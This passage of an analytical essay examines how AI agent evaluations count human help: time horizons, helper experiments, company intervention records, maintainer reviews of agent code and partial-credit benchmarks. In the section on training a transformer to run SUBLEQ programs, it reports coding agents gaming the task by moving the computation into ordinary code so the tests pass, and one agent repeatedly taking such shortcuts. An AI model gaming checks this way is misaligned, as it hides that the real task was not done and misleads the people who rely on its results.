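For long agent tasks, the arithmetic is enough to produce a steep rise in success, so a steep rise alone is not evidence that the model has gained a new ability. A real gain in ability can also cause one, as it would if a new model could suddenly do the hard step that stopped the blocked agent. The change is abrupt for the user too. Milestone scoring can reveal partial progress, but the library has no usable web page until the agent completes every step.

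### What this means for forecasts

The time horizon avoids part of this problem because it measures task length rather than the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks. In the step model, an agent with 98% reliability has a 50% horizon of 34 steps, which rises to 69 steps at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. The second gain in reliability is half the size of the first, yet both double the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how scores on short tasks can level off while horizons keep growing exponentially.

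Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and extrapolated that AI would reach month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Progress has since been faster. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

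Individual horizons have become hard to measure, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's enlarged task set (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. It now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The trend is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

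Forecasts of dependable unaided work are more uncertain still. An agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if its risk of failure were constant, but only about 37 seconds if its success rate followed a Weibull curve with shape 0.6. Ord points out that the type of curve METR uses gives 99% horizons twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does, and that neither clearly fits the data better. METR does not publish a 99% figure, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

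Work inside companies also differs from METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete at the same success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

Forecasters who want to know when agents will be useful should expect that to happen before agents can reliably succeed unaided. In the table, an agent with 95% reliability finishes 54% of its runs with two fixes, but it would need close to 99% reliability to finish as many unaided. Kapoor and colleagues' argument that near-success is an early warning therefore holds for forgetful agents but not for blocked ones.

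Some forecasters now rely on evidence that does not require agents to finish tasks alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An agent can contribute to such a speed-up even if it needs two fixes a day.

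## How far do results move when people may step in?

In the step model, one small fix helped a forgetful agent far more than a blocked one. When researchers ran real agents on the same tasks with and without help, the gain ranged from zero to 77 points. The gain depends heavily on what the helper contributed, which could be a missing fact, a hint or the hardest part of the work. It also depends on how many tries the unaided agent had.

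### People and simulated users as helpers

The largest gain comes from an experiment in which the helpers could do the tasks themselves. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which an agent proposes each action and carries it out within five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, do some steps by hand and give control back. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a test that runs on self-hosted websites.

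| | GPT-4o agent | Llama 3.1 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success with a person | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Steps done by the person | 1.14 of 7.50 | 4.15 of 8.92 |
| Tasks in which the agent took the last step | 52% | 5% |

People intervened a fairly similar number of times with the two agents, but a single intervention could last many steps. They did almost half of the work for the small Llama model and ended nearly all of its successful tasks. With their help, its success rate rose from 4% to 81%. People working without any agent completed 89% of the tasks, so this agent made them slightly worse, and the rise mostly reflects the helpers' ability.

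The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret. Some interventions corrected small mistakes, such as clicking "Customers" instead of "Orders" when looking for an order, or repeating an invalid action. But the agent took the last step in only slightly more tasks than it had completed alone, so a person took the last step in most of the additional successes. That step may have been one easy click or the discovery of the answer, and the averages don't show which. The unaided agent also got no extra attempts to match the time the helper spent.

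In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to simulate users. Their Microsoft system, a team of agents running on GPT-4o, attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, reading files and writing code. The system answered 30.3% correctly alone, 42.6% with a simulated user running on the stronger model o4-mini, and 51.9% with a simulated user running on GPT-4o that had a human-written plan for solving each question.

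The agents asked the o4-mini user for help in 4.3% of tasks and the user with the solution plan in 10%. These requests can account for less than half of either gain, even if every one turned a failure into a success. Both users also commented on the agents' plan before the work began, and gave an answer themselves if the agents had none. The user with the solution plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Despite careful instructions, it also gave away the correct answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. Much of its contribution was therefore the hard part of the solution.

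The experiment did not compare the help with a second unaided attempt, so it cannot show how much better the help was than a retry. If two unaided runs on the same question were independent, at least one would succeed 51% of the time (1 − 0.697²), almost exactly the rate with the solution plan. A real retry would help less, because agents tend to fail the same questions again and someone would have to recognise the right answer.

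Sometimes the agent needs a fact that it cannot work out. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and software tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. In one task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how quick they must be. The agent can question a simulated person, who reveals a detail only if the question is about that detail. Every agent had three attempts under each condition and needed to succeed only once.

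Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the details from the start, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the software tasks, no model that had to ask completed more than 9.4%. Agents that could not ask completed almost no tasks, because the researchers kept only tasks that models could hardly ever pass without the missing details.

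The difference between having to ask for missing details and being given them is more informative. An agent usually has to start work before it can notice what is missing, and Claude obtained only 61% of the missing details on the database tasks. A competent agent would need these details too, so providing them is not an avoidable intervention. But the same agent will score much lower if the helper waits for questions than if the helper volunteers the facts, so a rule that "the agent may receive missing information" is too vague.

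### Training a transformer to act as a computer

In a longer project, a helper can also contribute ideas. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos (writing as dimitrisp) describes a March 2026 experiment with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had to build a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that could run computer programs one instruction at a time.

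The programs were in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or less. The agents were allowed to train the network on examples or set its internal values by hand, but not to write the instruction into the surrounding code. The network had to reach 99% accuracy on tests that included whole programs, such as integer division.

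In the first round, the agents worked mostly alone. Both tried to train a network and failed. Codex then moved one part of the calculation after another into ordinary code until its system passed the tests. Claude Code took a similar shortcut and also used an unusual component. When Papailiopoulos asked Claude Code whether its system was a real transformer, it said no. It then built a real one with values set by hand, and that passed all the tests.

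Kapoor and colleagues describe the autonomous round as a failure for both agents, which is correct for the goal in the title, since neither had *trained* a computer. But after a single critical question, Claude Code produced a legitimate hand-built one, which the instructions had allowed.

Papailiopoulos wanted a trained network and gave much more help in the second round, sending Claude Code 22 messages. Two stopped it from breaking the rules again. In another, Papailiopoulos suggested that the network handle numbers as bytes, which reduced its vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. Papailiopoulos calls this arguably the most important reason that the training worked. The agent did all the programming and had some useful ideas of its own about the order of training. The resulting network was correct on more than 99.5% of about 800 tests with programs that were not in its training data.

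Codex received about 26 messages, most of which told it to keep trying, use a bigger model or train for longer. It never reached 99% and kept taking shortcuts. But it was working with numbers up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's system only handled numbers from −128 to 127. Papailiopoulos accepts that the experiment cannot show which agent is better.

The byte suggestion was more than a small fix. One of Papailiopoulos's students had tried the same problem about two years earlier, and the group gave up after a couple of weeks. The guided success therefore shows that an agent can carry out an expert's idea very well, but it does not show that the agent was one trivial error away from finishing alone.

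### Is it enough to point out the error?

The Codex messages suggest that encouragement achieves little, but one uncontrolled case is weak evidence. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) compared different amounts of help more carefully in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated environments, such as a telecom company's customer service. They restored the situation right after each error and had up to 12 models continue from there. The models received no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or guidance on how to repair it.

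The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of its unaided runs. The rate was 15% with a notice that something had gone wrong, 16% with the location of the problem and 27% with repair guidance. Across all models, the rate was 2% without help, stayed at 2% with the notice or the location, and rose to 5% with guidance.

These rates are low partly because the standard was strict. The model had to undo the error, finish the task and, if there was a customer, tell them about the error. Some errors were also impossible to undo. With guidance, the best model recovered from 54% of the errors that had a known fix in the customer-service and tool-use environments.

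Here, fixing an error often did not put the agent back on course, as the step model had assumed it would. With guidance, the models corrected 11% of the errors but fully recovered from fewer than half of those. On a subset of 18 errors, the researchers also supplied the exact commands for the correction. This raised the share of errors corrected by another 14 percentage points, but the share with a full recovery rose by only 3, which could be chance. In another check, the software made the correction before the model continued, and in 20 of 180 runs the model undid it at least once.

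Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, some of them small, and they usually continued from a different model's error. A stronger agent might respond better to help with its own mistake. Still, an evaluator who corrects one error and then counts the run as a success is assuming that the agent would have completed the task from there, which is often wrong.

### What makes an error decisive?

Other researchers start from a failed run and look for the one error that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define this error counterfactually, by what would have happened without it. An error at step t is decisive if the run would succeed with a correct action at that step, the same steps before it, and later actions adjusted so that they are correct too. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

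This definition is generous because it assumes that later actions are correct. If an agent made an early slip and later reached a step it could not do, the slip would still count as decisive, because the definition also supplies a correct action for the hard step. To measure how much one fix helps, an evaluator has to correct one action and let the same agent do the rest.

For Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, three experts labelled 184 failures by reading the failed runs, without rerunning anything. The runs came from 127 systems, most of them teams of agents built for one question. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the best automatic method found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, most often because a run contained several separate attempts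 at the task, each with its own fatal error.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how much individual steps lowered an agent's chance of success. They took failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench, restored the state after different steps, and let the agent continue many times from each. If V(t) is the agent's chance of success after step t, the damage done by that step is V(t − 1) − V(t). A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 10% does 50 percentage points of damage, even if the first error message appears much later.

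This took an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs. Four language models then read the transcripts and named the first mistake in each. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps they named, and only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest fall. A human expert's labels were not clearly better, since 5 of the 10 labeled steps that the researchers tested showed no fall.

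Many runs also had no decisive error. About two thirds of the models' labels came from runs in which no single fall made up half of the total loss. Someone reading such a transcript will still find a first mistake and may reasonably believe it ruined the run, but correcting it would not restore most of what the agent lost.

### One correction, then the same agent again

The most direct test is to correct one step and let the agent continue. Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, does this by editing an instruction or a plan at the suspected error. On failed runs, 17.6% of the edited attempts succeeded on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on easier GAIA questions, and 49% on GSMPlus, a set of mathematical word problems. AgentErrorBench, another dataset from 2025, identifies the root causes of failures. As Dokme and colleagues describe it, the correction becomes feedback for a new attempt, so the result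 combines the effect of the advice with the effect of trying again.

Ma and colleagues did not measure how often runs would succeed if resumed without an edit. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) included this control in *MASIF*. They resumed runs from a local error twice, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. The table gives the share of failed runs that each method rescued.

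| System and tasks | Original step kept | Step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. On GSMPlus, simply continuing the failed runs again turned 42.1% of them into successes. DoVer's 49% came from the same tasks and a similar system, so retries may account for most of it, although the two studies used different failed runs.

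Another reason for caution about the large gains on exam questions is that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while many of the agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model. When the task is one short question, a corrected line of reasoning may contain most of the answer. The longer GAIA and web-research tasks leave the agent more to do after a correction, and the gains on them were small or absent.

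Some of those longer failures had a simple cause that editing messages could not fix. Ma and colleagues found that their web-browsing agent had no command for scrolling to the bottom of a page and could not process PDF files. They repaired both faults without doing any of the agent's reasoning, and DoVer could then solve three GAIA cases in which its edits had been inconclusive.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) limited the helper's contribution most strictly. Small agents worked on tasks in a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries or recording damaged stock. A helper model then read the transcript of a failed run. It was told that the run had failed but not why, and it could replace only one action. The software removed any explanatory text from that action, so the helper could not pass on a plan. The same agent then continued from the new action five times, and the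 researchers compared these runs with five in which it repeated its original action.

With the best helper, Grok 4.7, the agents succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, 51 percentage points more than with their original actions. The other 12 helpers raised success by 32 to 48 points, and none of the differences between helpers was statistically reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be rescued by any helper. In the control, restarting at a random step without any correction led to success 27.7% of the time.

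In one run, the agent paid the correct refunds but did not send the customer a complete email. When a helper replaced only the email, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five without the correction. Another helper changed a refund that was already right, and all five continuations failed. When the agent repeated its original action at that step instead, three in five succeeded.

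Helpers chose to correct the last step in 117 of their 792 valid answers, and 90% of those corrections worked. These are the clearest cases of an agent that had nearly finished. In another 17 failures, the agent had never opened an attached image. The average gain for these was 50 points, and often the helper only had to make the agent look at the image. These gains can fairly be credited to removing a small obstacle, since one action completed so little of the task.

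The result does not apply to every failure, however. Canale and Soulis left out runs that had reached the step limit and kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. This makes the rescues more convincing, because luck explains less of them, but it also means that an agent that keeps failing to open attachments, for example, will need the same help next time.

The helpers also had hindsight. In a separate test, the researchers had four of the same models watch the failing runs step by step, without knowing how they would end, and let each intervene once before an irreversible action. The gain from GPT-6.1 Sol's help fell from 45 points to 31, partly because it often stepped in too early. The gains from the other three models' help showed no reliable change.

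## How much human repair does agents' work need in practice?

Records of real work can show how often people intervened but not how often they needed to, because the person who wants the result decides when to step in and there is rarely a second run for comparison. In the experiments with helpers, researchers controlled who could step in, and several of the experiments compared the results with runs that nobody had corrected.

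### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents' success rate on researchers' tasks had generally risen from January to July, for both shorter and longer tasks. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

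The figure on interventions covers only the successes. If 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded, for example, people intervened in more than 30 of the 60 and the agents finished fewer than 30 alone.

OpenAI took these figures from ordinary work, not from a controlled test. It used an AI agent to classify past sessions by outcome and by how long the work would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its graph of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

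Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and the other 40 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 67% (40 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The unclear tasks may also differ in kind from the rest, since it is usually easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is sound.

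The users and tasks were not a random sample either. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they delegated more long and high-level tasks over the year. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI published new estimates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), all of the following success rates exclude tasks in which a person intervened:

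| Tasks | Period | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

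A task that an agent finished after a single hint therefore lowers these rates as much as a complete failure does. Udinmwen (2026) overlooked this in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which reports that agents "fail 75%" of the tasks in the last row, although that 75% includes any tasks that agents finished with help.

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, October's 46% on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on tasks twice as long, not 35%. The tasks probably differ in difficulty, and researchers may also hand over a long task only if they expect the agent to succeed.

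Such choices also make the improvement since March hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents and better delegation could both have contributed.

Combining the two reports gives only a guess at the total success rate, because the September statement covers an earlier period and OpenAI has since changed its method. If people had also intervened in more than half of October's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, the 35% would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate would be above 70%.

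OpenAI's staff find the agents useful despite the help they need. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

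According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. A task that needed a person to fix the last step could therefore count as led by Claude, but would not count towards OpenAI's 46%.

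### What makes people step in?

A smaller study of web users gives more detail than OpenAI's figures, which do not show what the people who intervened were doing. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using CowPilot, the browser extension that lets a user pause an agent and take over. Each person did ten set tasks, such as searching for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, and ten of their own choice, which produced 400 runs with more than 4,200 actions.

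On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task, spending 24 seconds on them, and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they had chosen, spending 14 seconds. These averages imply that people did about 16% of all steps. However, Guo and colleagues also report a total of 1,476 human steps, which would be 35%, so the true share is unclear.

Many interventions corrected an error. An agent might choose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or repeat an invalid action until the user stepped in. In other cases the agent had ignored an explicit condition, such as shoes under $100, or the user thought to name a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only after seeing what the agent was about to buy.

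People also took over when a website was hard for the agent to operate, for example because of a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA. Some stopped the agent as a precaution, especially before an action they could not undo.

Some of these interventions are stronger evidence against the agent than others. A competent agent would have respected the $100 limit, so that correction was avoidable. No agent could have known which toothpaste the user preferred, although a good one might have asked. When a user stops an agent as a precaution, nobody finds out whether it was about to make a mistake.

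Guo and colleagues also grouped the users by how often they stepped in, how many steps they took, when they did so and whether they gave control back:

| Pattern | When the user steps in | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively and fairly early | The user gives control back |
| Hands-on | Often and fairly late | The user and the agent take turns |
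| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The user keeps control and often finishes the task |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show how common each pattern is. Still, counting interventions can hide the differences between groups. A collaborative user might correct a search filter and let the agent do the rest, while a takeover user might complete the whole purchase by hand. Both runs would count as successes with one intervention.

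Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would want to step in, and built them into agents that could consult the user at those moments. People rated these agents 36.8% more useful than the originals. For some tasks, users may find an agent that asks a question at the right time more useful than one that works entirely alone.

### Interventions that repair nothing

Larger records from Anthropic show how much the number of interventions depends on the user's habits. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic's researchers analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A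 turn is one stretch of the agent's work.)

The interruption rate can nearly double as users gain experience, even if the agent makes no more errors than before, because they supervise it differently. A new user who approves every action can stop a mistake before it happens, while an experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong.

Approvals can distort the count much more. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a text by Anthropic's researchers that The Greek Courier reposted. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. If an evaluator counts every approval as an intervention, a faultless run with ten requests has ten interventions, although the user repaired nothing and only had ten chances to stop the agent.

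Users also interrupt agents when nothing has gone wrong. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the reasons Anthropic found for interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was stuck or slow, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. An end-to-end test would record that 7% as failures, although the user no longer needed the agent to finish.

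Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. An evaluator who counts each answer as an intervention will score an agent that asks lower than one that guesses. But guessing may leave the user worse off, as it did in the tests where agents had to ask for missing details.

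Some decisions belong to people however capable the agent is. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's answer determines whether the repair is deployed, so it is an intervention. If the company wants a person to make that decision, Claude was right to stop and ask.

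People also change their minds. A researcher may see an early result and ask for a different experiment, which makes the original goal obsolete. Counting the new instruction as a repair would blame the agent for the researcher's decision.

OpenAI does not break down its September figure by kind of intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that more than half of the successful longer tasks "required" a person to intervene, but the figure shows only that a person did intervene. Some interventions were probably essential, but others may have saved a few minutes or changed the goal, and some agents might have recovered without help.

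The help an agent gets also depends on who is using it. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that success depended on how well the person understood the problem. OpenAI's researchers know their field unusually well, so they may notice a mistake early and correct it in one sentence, where another user would let the agent continue or give it bad advice.

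### Code that passes its tests but is not ready

Some repairs happen after the agent has stopped, so a count of interventions during the run misses them. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts the day after releasing them with many other results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts the same day.

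Researchers have studied this later work most closely in software. METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, published in August 2025, examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, with the necessary software already installed. It then ran tests the agent had not seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

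The agent passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff also read 15 of its submissions to judge whether a project could accept them without substantial further work. None of the 15 was ready, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four submissions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and two had other weaknesses that would make the code hard to read or maintain. One had a fault in its main function that the tests did not detect. Submissions that failed the tests had most of the same defects at similar rates, but all of them also had faults in their main function.

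Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of defect, so correcting only one kind would not have made any of them ready. In the model of the forgetful agent, by contrast, one fix rescued many runs because most failures contained only one or two errors. Many of the defects in the submissions still look trivial individually. For example, a person can tell an agent in one sentence that it forgot the documentation.

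METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready. The four that passed the tests would need 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on an average task. These figures imply an average of about 48 minutes for the submissions that failed. If the estimates are right, even failed attempts could save some time, but passing ones still needed substantial work. The estimates came from METR's own staff rather than the projects' developers, and METR calls them very rough.

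The result also reflects the standards of these projects. Large, long-running projects need thorough documentation and tests, while a small program for private use may not. METR had put little effort into eliciting better performance, and suggested that better instructions or a better scaffold might remove some of the defects.

In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents. The maintainers came from three projects and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. The agents used five models, and their changes addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test.

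To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so that an agent whose work was accepted as often as the human solutions would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24 points below after it.

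The difference is even larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when automatic tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The exact values are uncertain because METR had to extrapolate from SWE-bench tasks, most of which are of similar length.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't capture. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, such as not following the project's conventions. These still counted as failures under METR's rule, although a person could probably have repaired them with less effort than solutions that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, then improved mainly on code quality.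 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models have advanced quickly since.

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, because each agent had only one attempt and received no comments on it. Human developers usually get a review, make changes and submit the work again. The study shows how often an agent's first version was good enough. To find out how much repair the rest needed, METR would have had to send the maintainers' comments to the agents and record how many rounds of review and how much of the maintainers' time it took to reach an acceptable version.

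## Can the amount of help be turned into a score?

METR measured how many minutes of repair by a person its agents' code needed. Evaluators have also given credit for the parts of a task that an agent finished, tested each stage separately and multiplied the success rates, measured an expert's hints in bits, and counted interventions.

### Partial credit on long computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks that involve desktop programs and 31 purpose-built websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a written guide, picking the right amount from a receipt that shows several, comparing it with bank records and finding the employee's number in an old claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes one of the figures.

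When the agent stops, software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the transcript of a talk, the developer Mengqi Yuan explains that the checkpoints have different weights. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while getting the information the whole task depends on right earns much more. The order in which the agent does the work does not affect the score.

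The benchmark's full completion score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and its partial score is the average credit over all tasks. The first row of this table comes from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, as of early December 2026, and the other rows come from the paper. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a completed task contributes 100% to the average.

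| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks, so which model ranks higher depends on the score used.

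An average of 43% on unfinished tasks could mean that the agent got a little under halfway on all of them, or that it nearly finished half and made no progress on the rest. The paper's analysis of agent behaviour suggests that near-finishes were not typical. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31%. Among the runs that earned any credit, the median score was 0.44. However, Yuan said agents commonly pass a difficult checkpoint and miss a simple one, often because by step 300 they have lost track of a number they read near the start.

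More working time can raise the partial score without producing many more finished tasks. On the leaderboard, raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 300 to 500 steps lifts its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its full completion only from 13.0% to 13.9%, which is one more task. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes more generally that extra computation raises partial credit rather than completion. Its comparison between models supports this less well, because Claude Opus 4.8 produces about six times as much text as GPT-5.5 and scores 5 points higher on partial credit but almost 8 points higher on full completion.

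The gap between the scores also widens as tasks get longer. None of the models in the paper's comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

The newest published results are mostly partial scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, gives these figures for the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version:

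| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

The page does not report what share of the tasks Fable 5.2 fully completed, and the partial score leaves that share very uncertain. If Fable 5.2 earned an average of 60% on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 5 did on the older version, it completed about 73% of the tasks. If it averaged 80% on them, it completed about 47%. That difference would matter a great deal to a company that wants to hand over whole tasks.

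Readers can also mistake a partial score for the share of tasks completed. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists as a partial score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts only full completion and keeps the partial scores in its downloadable data.

Even two results of the same kind may not be comparable. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and tools, once at 44.3% full completion and once at 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference. Steel warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report results on only part of the test. Anthropic also changed some tasks and grading for its run of Fable 5.1, which reached 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion.

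Requiring full completion is stricter than giving partial credit, but not always more accurate. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. The risk of wrongly failing a run grows with the number of checks. If each of 27 checks rejected correct work once in 200 times, independently of the others, 13% of perfect runs would count as failures. Under partial credit, each such error would usually lower the score by only a few points.

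Another choice is whether later work should count if earlier work was wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. If the agent with the library page had published it but forgotten to shrink the photograph, the sixth of ten steps, it would score 90% if every completed step counted. It would score only 50% if scoring stopped at the first error, although the library would have a working page with a photograph that loads slowly. The stricter score suits tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as a calculation based on collected figures.

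### Testing one stage at a time

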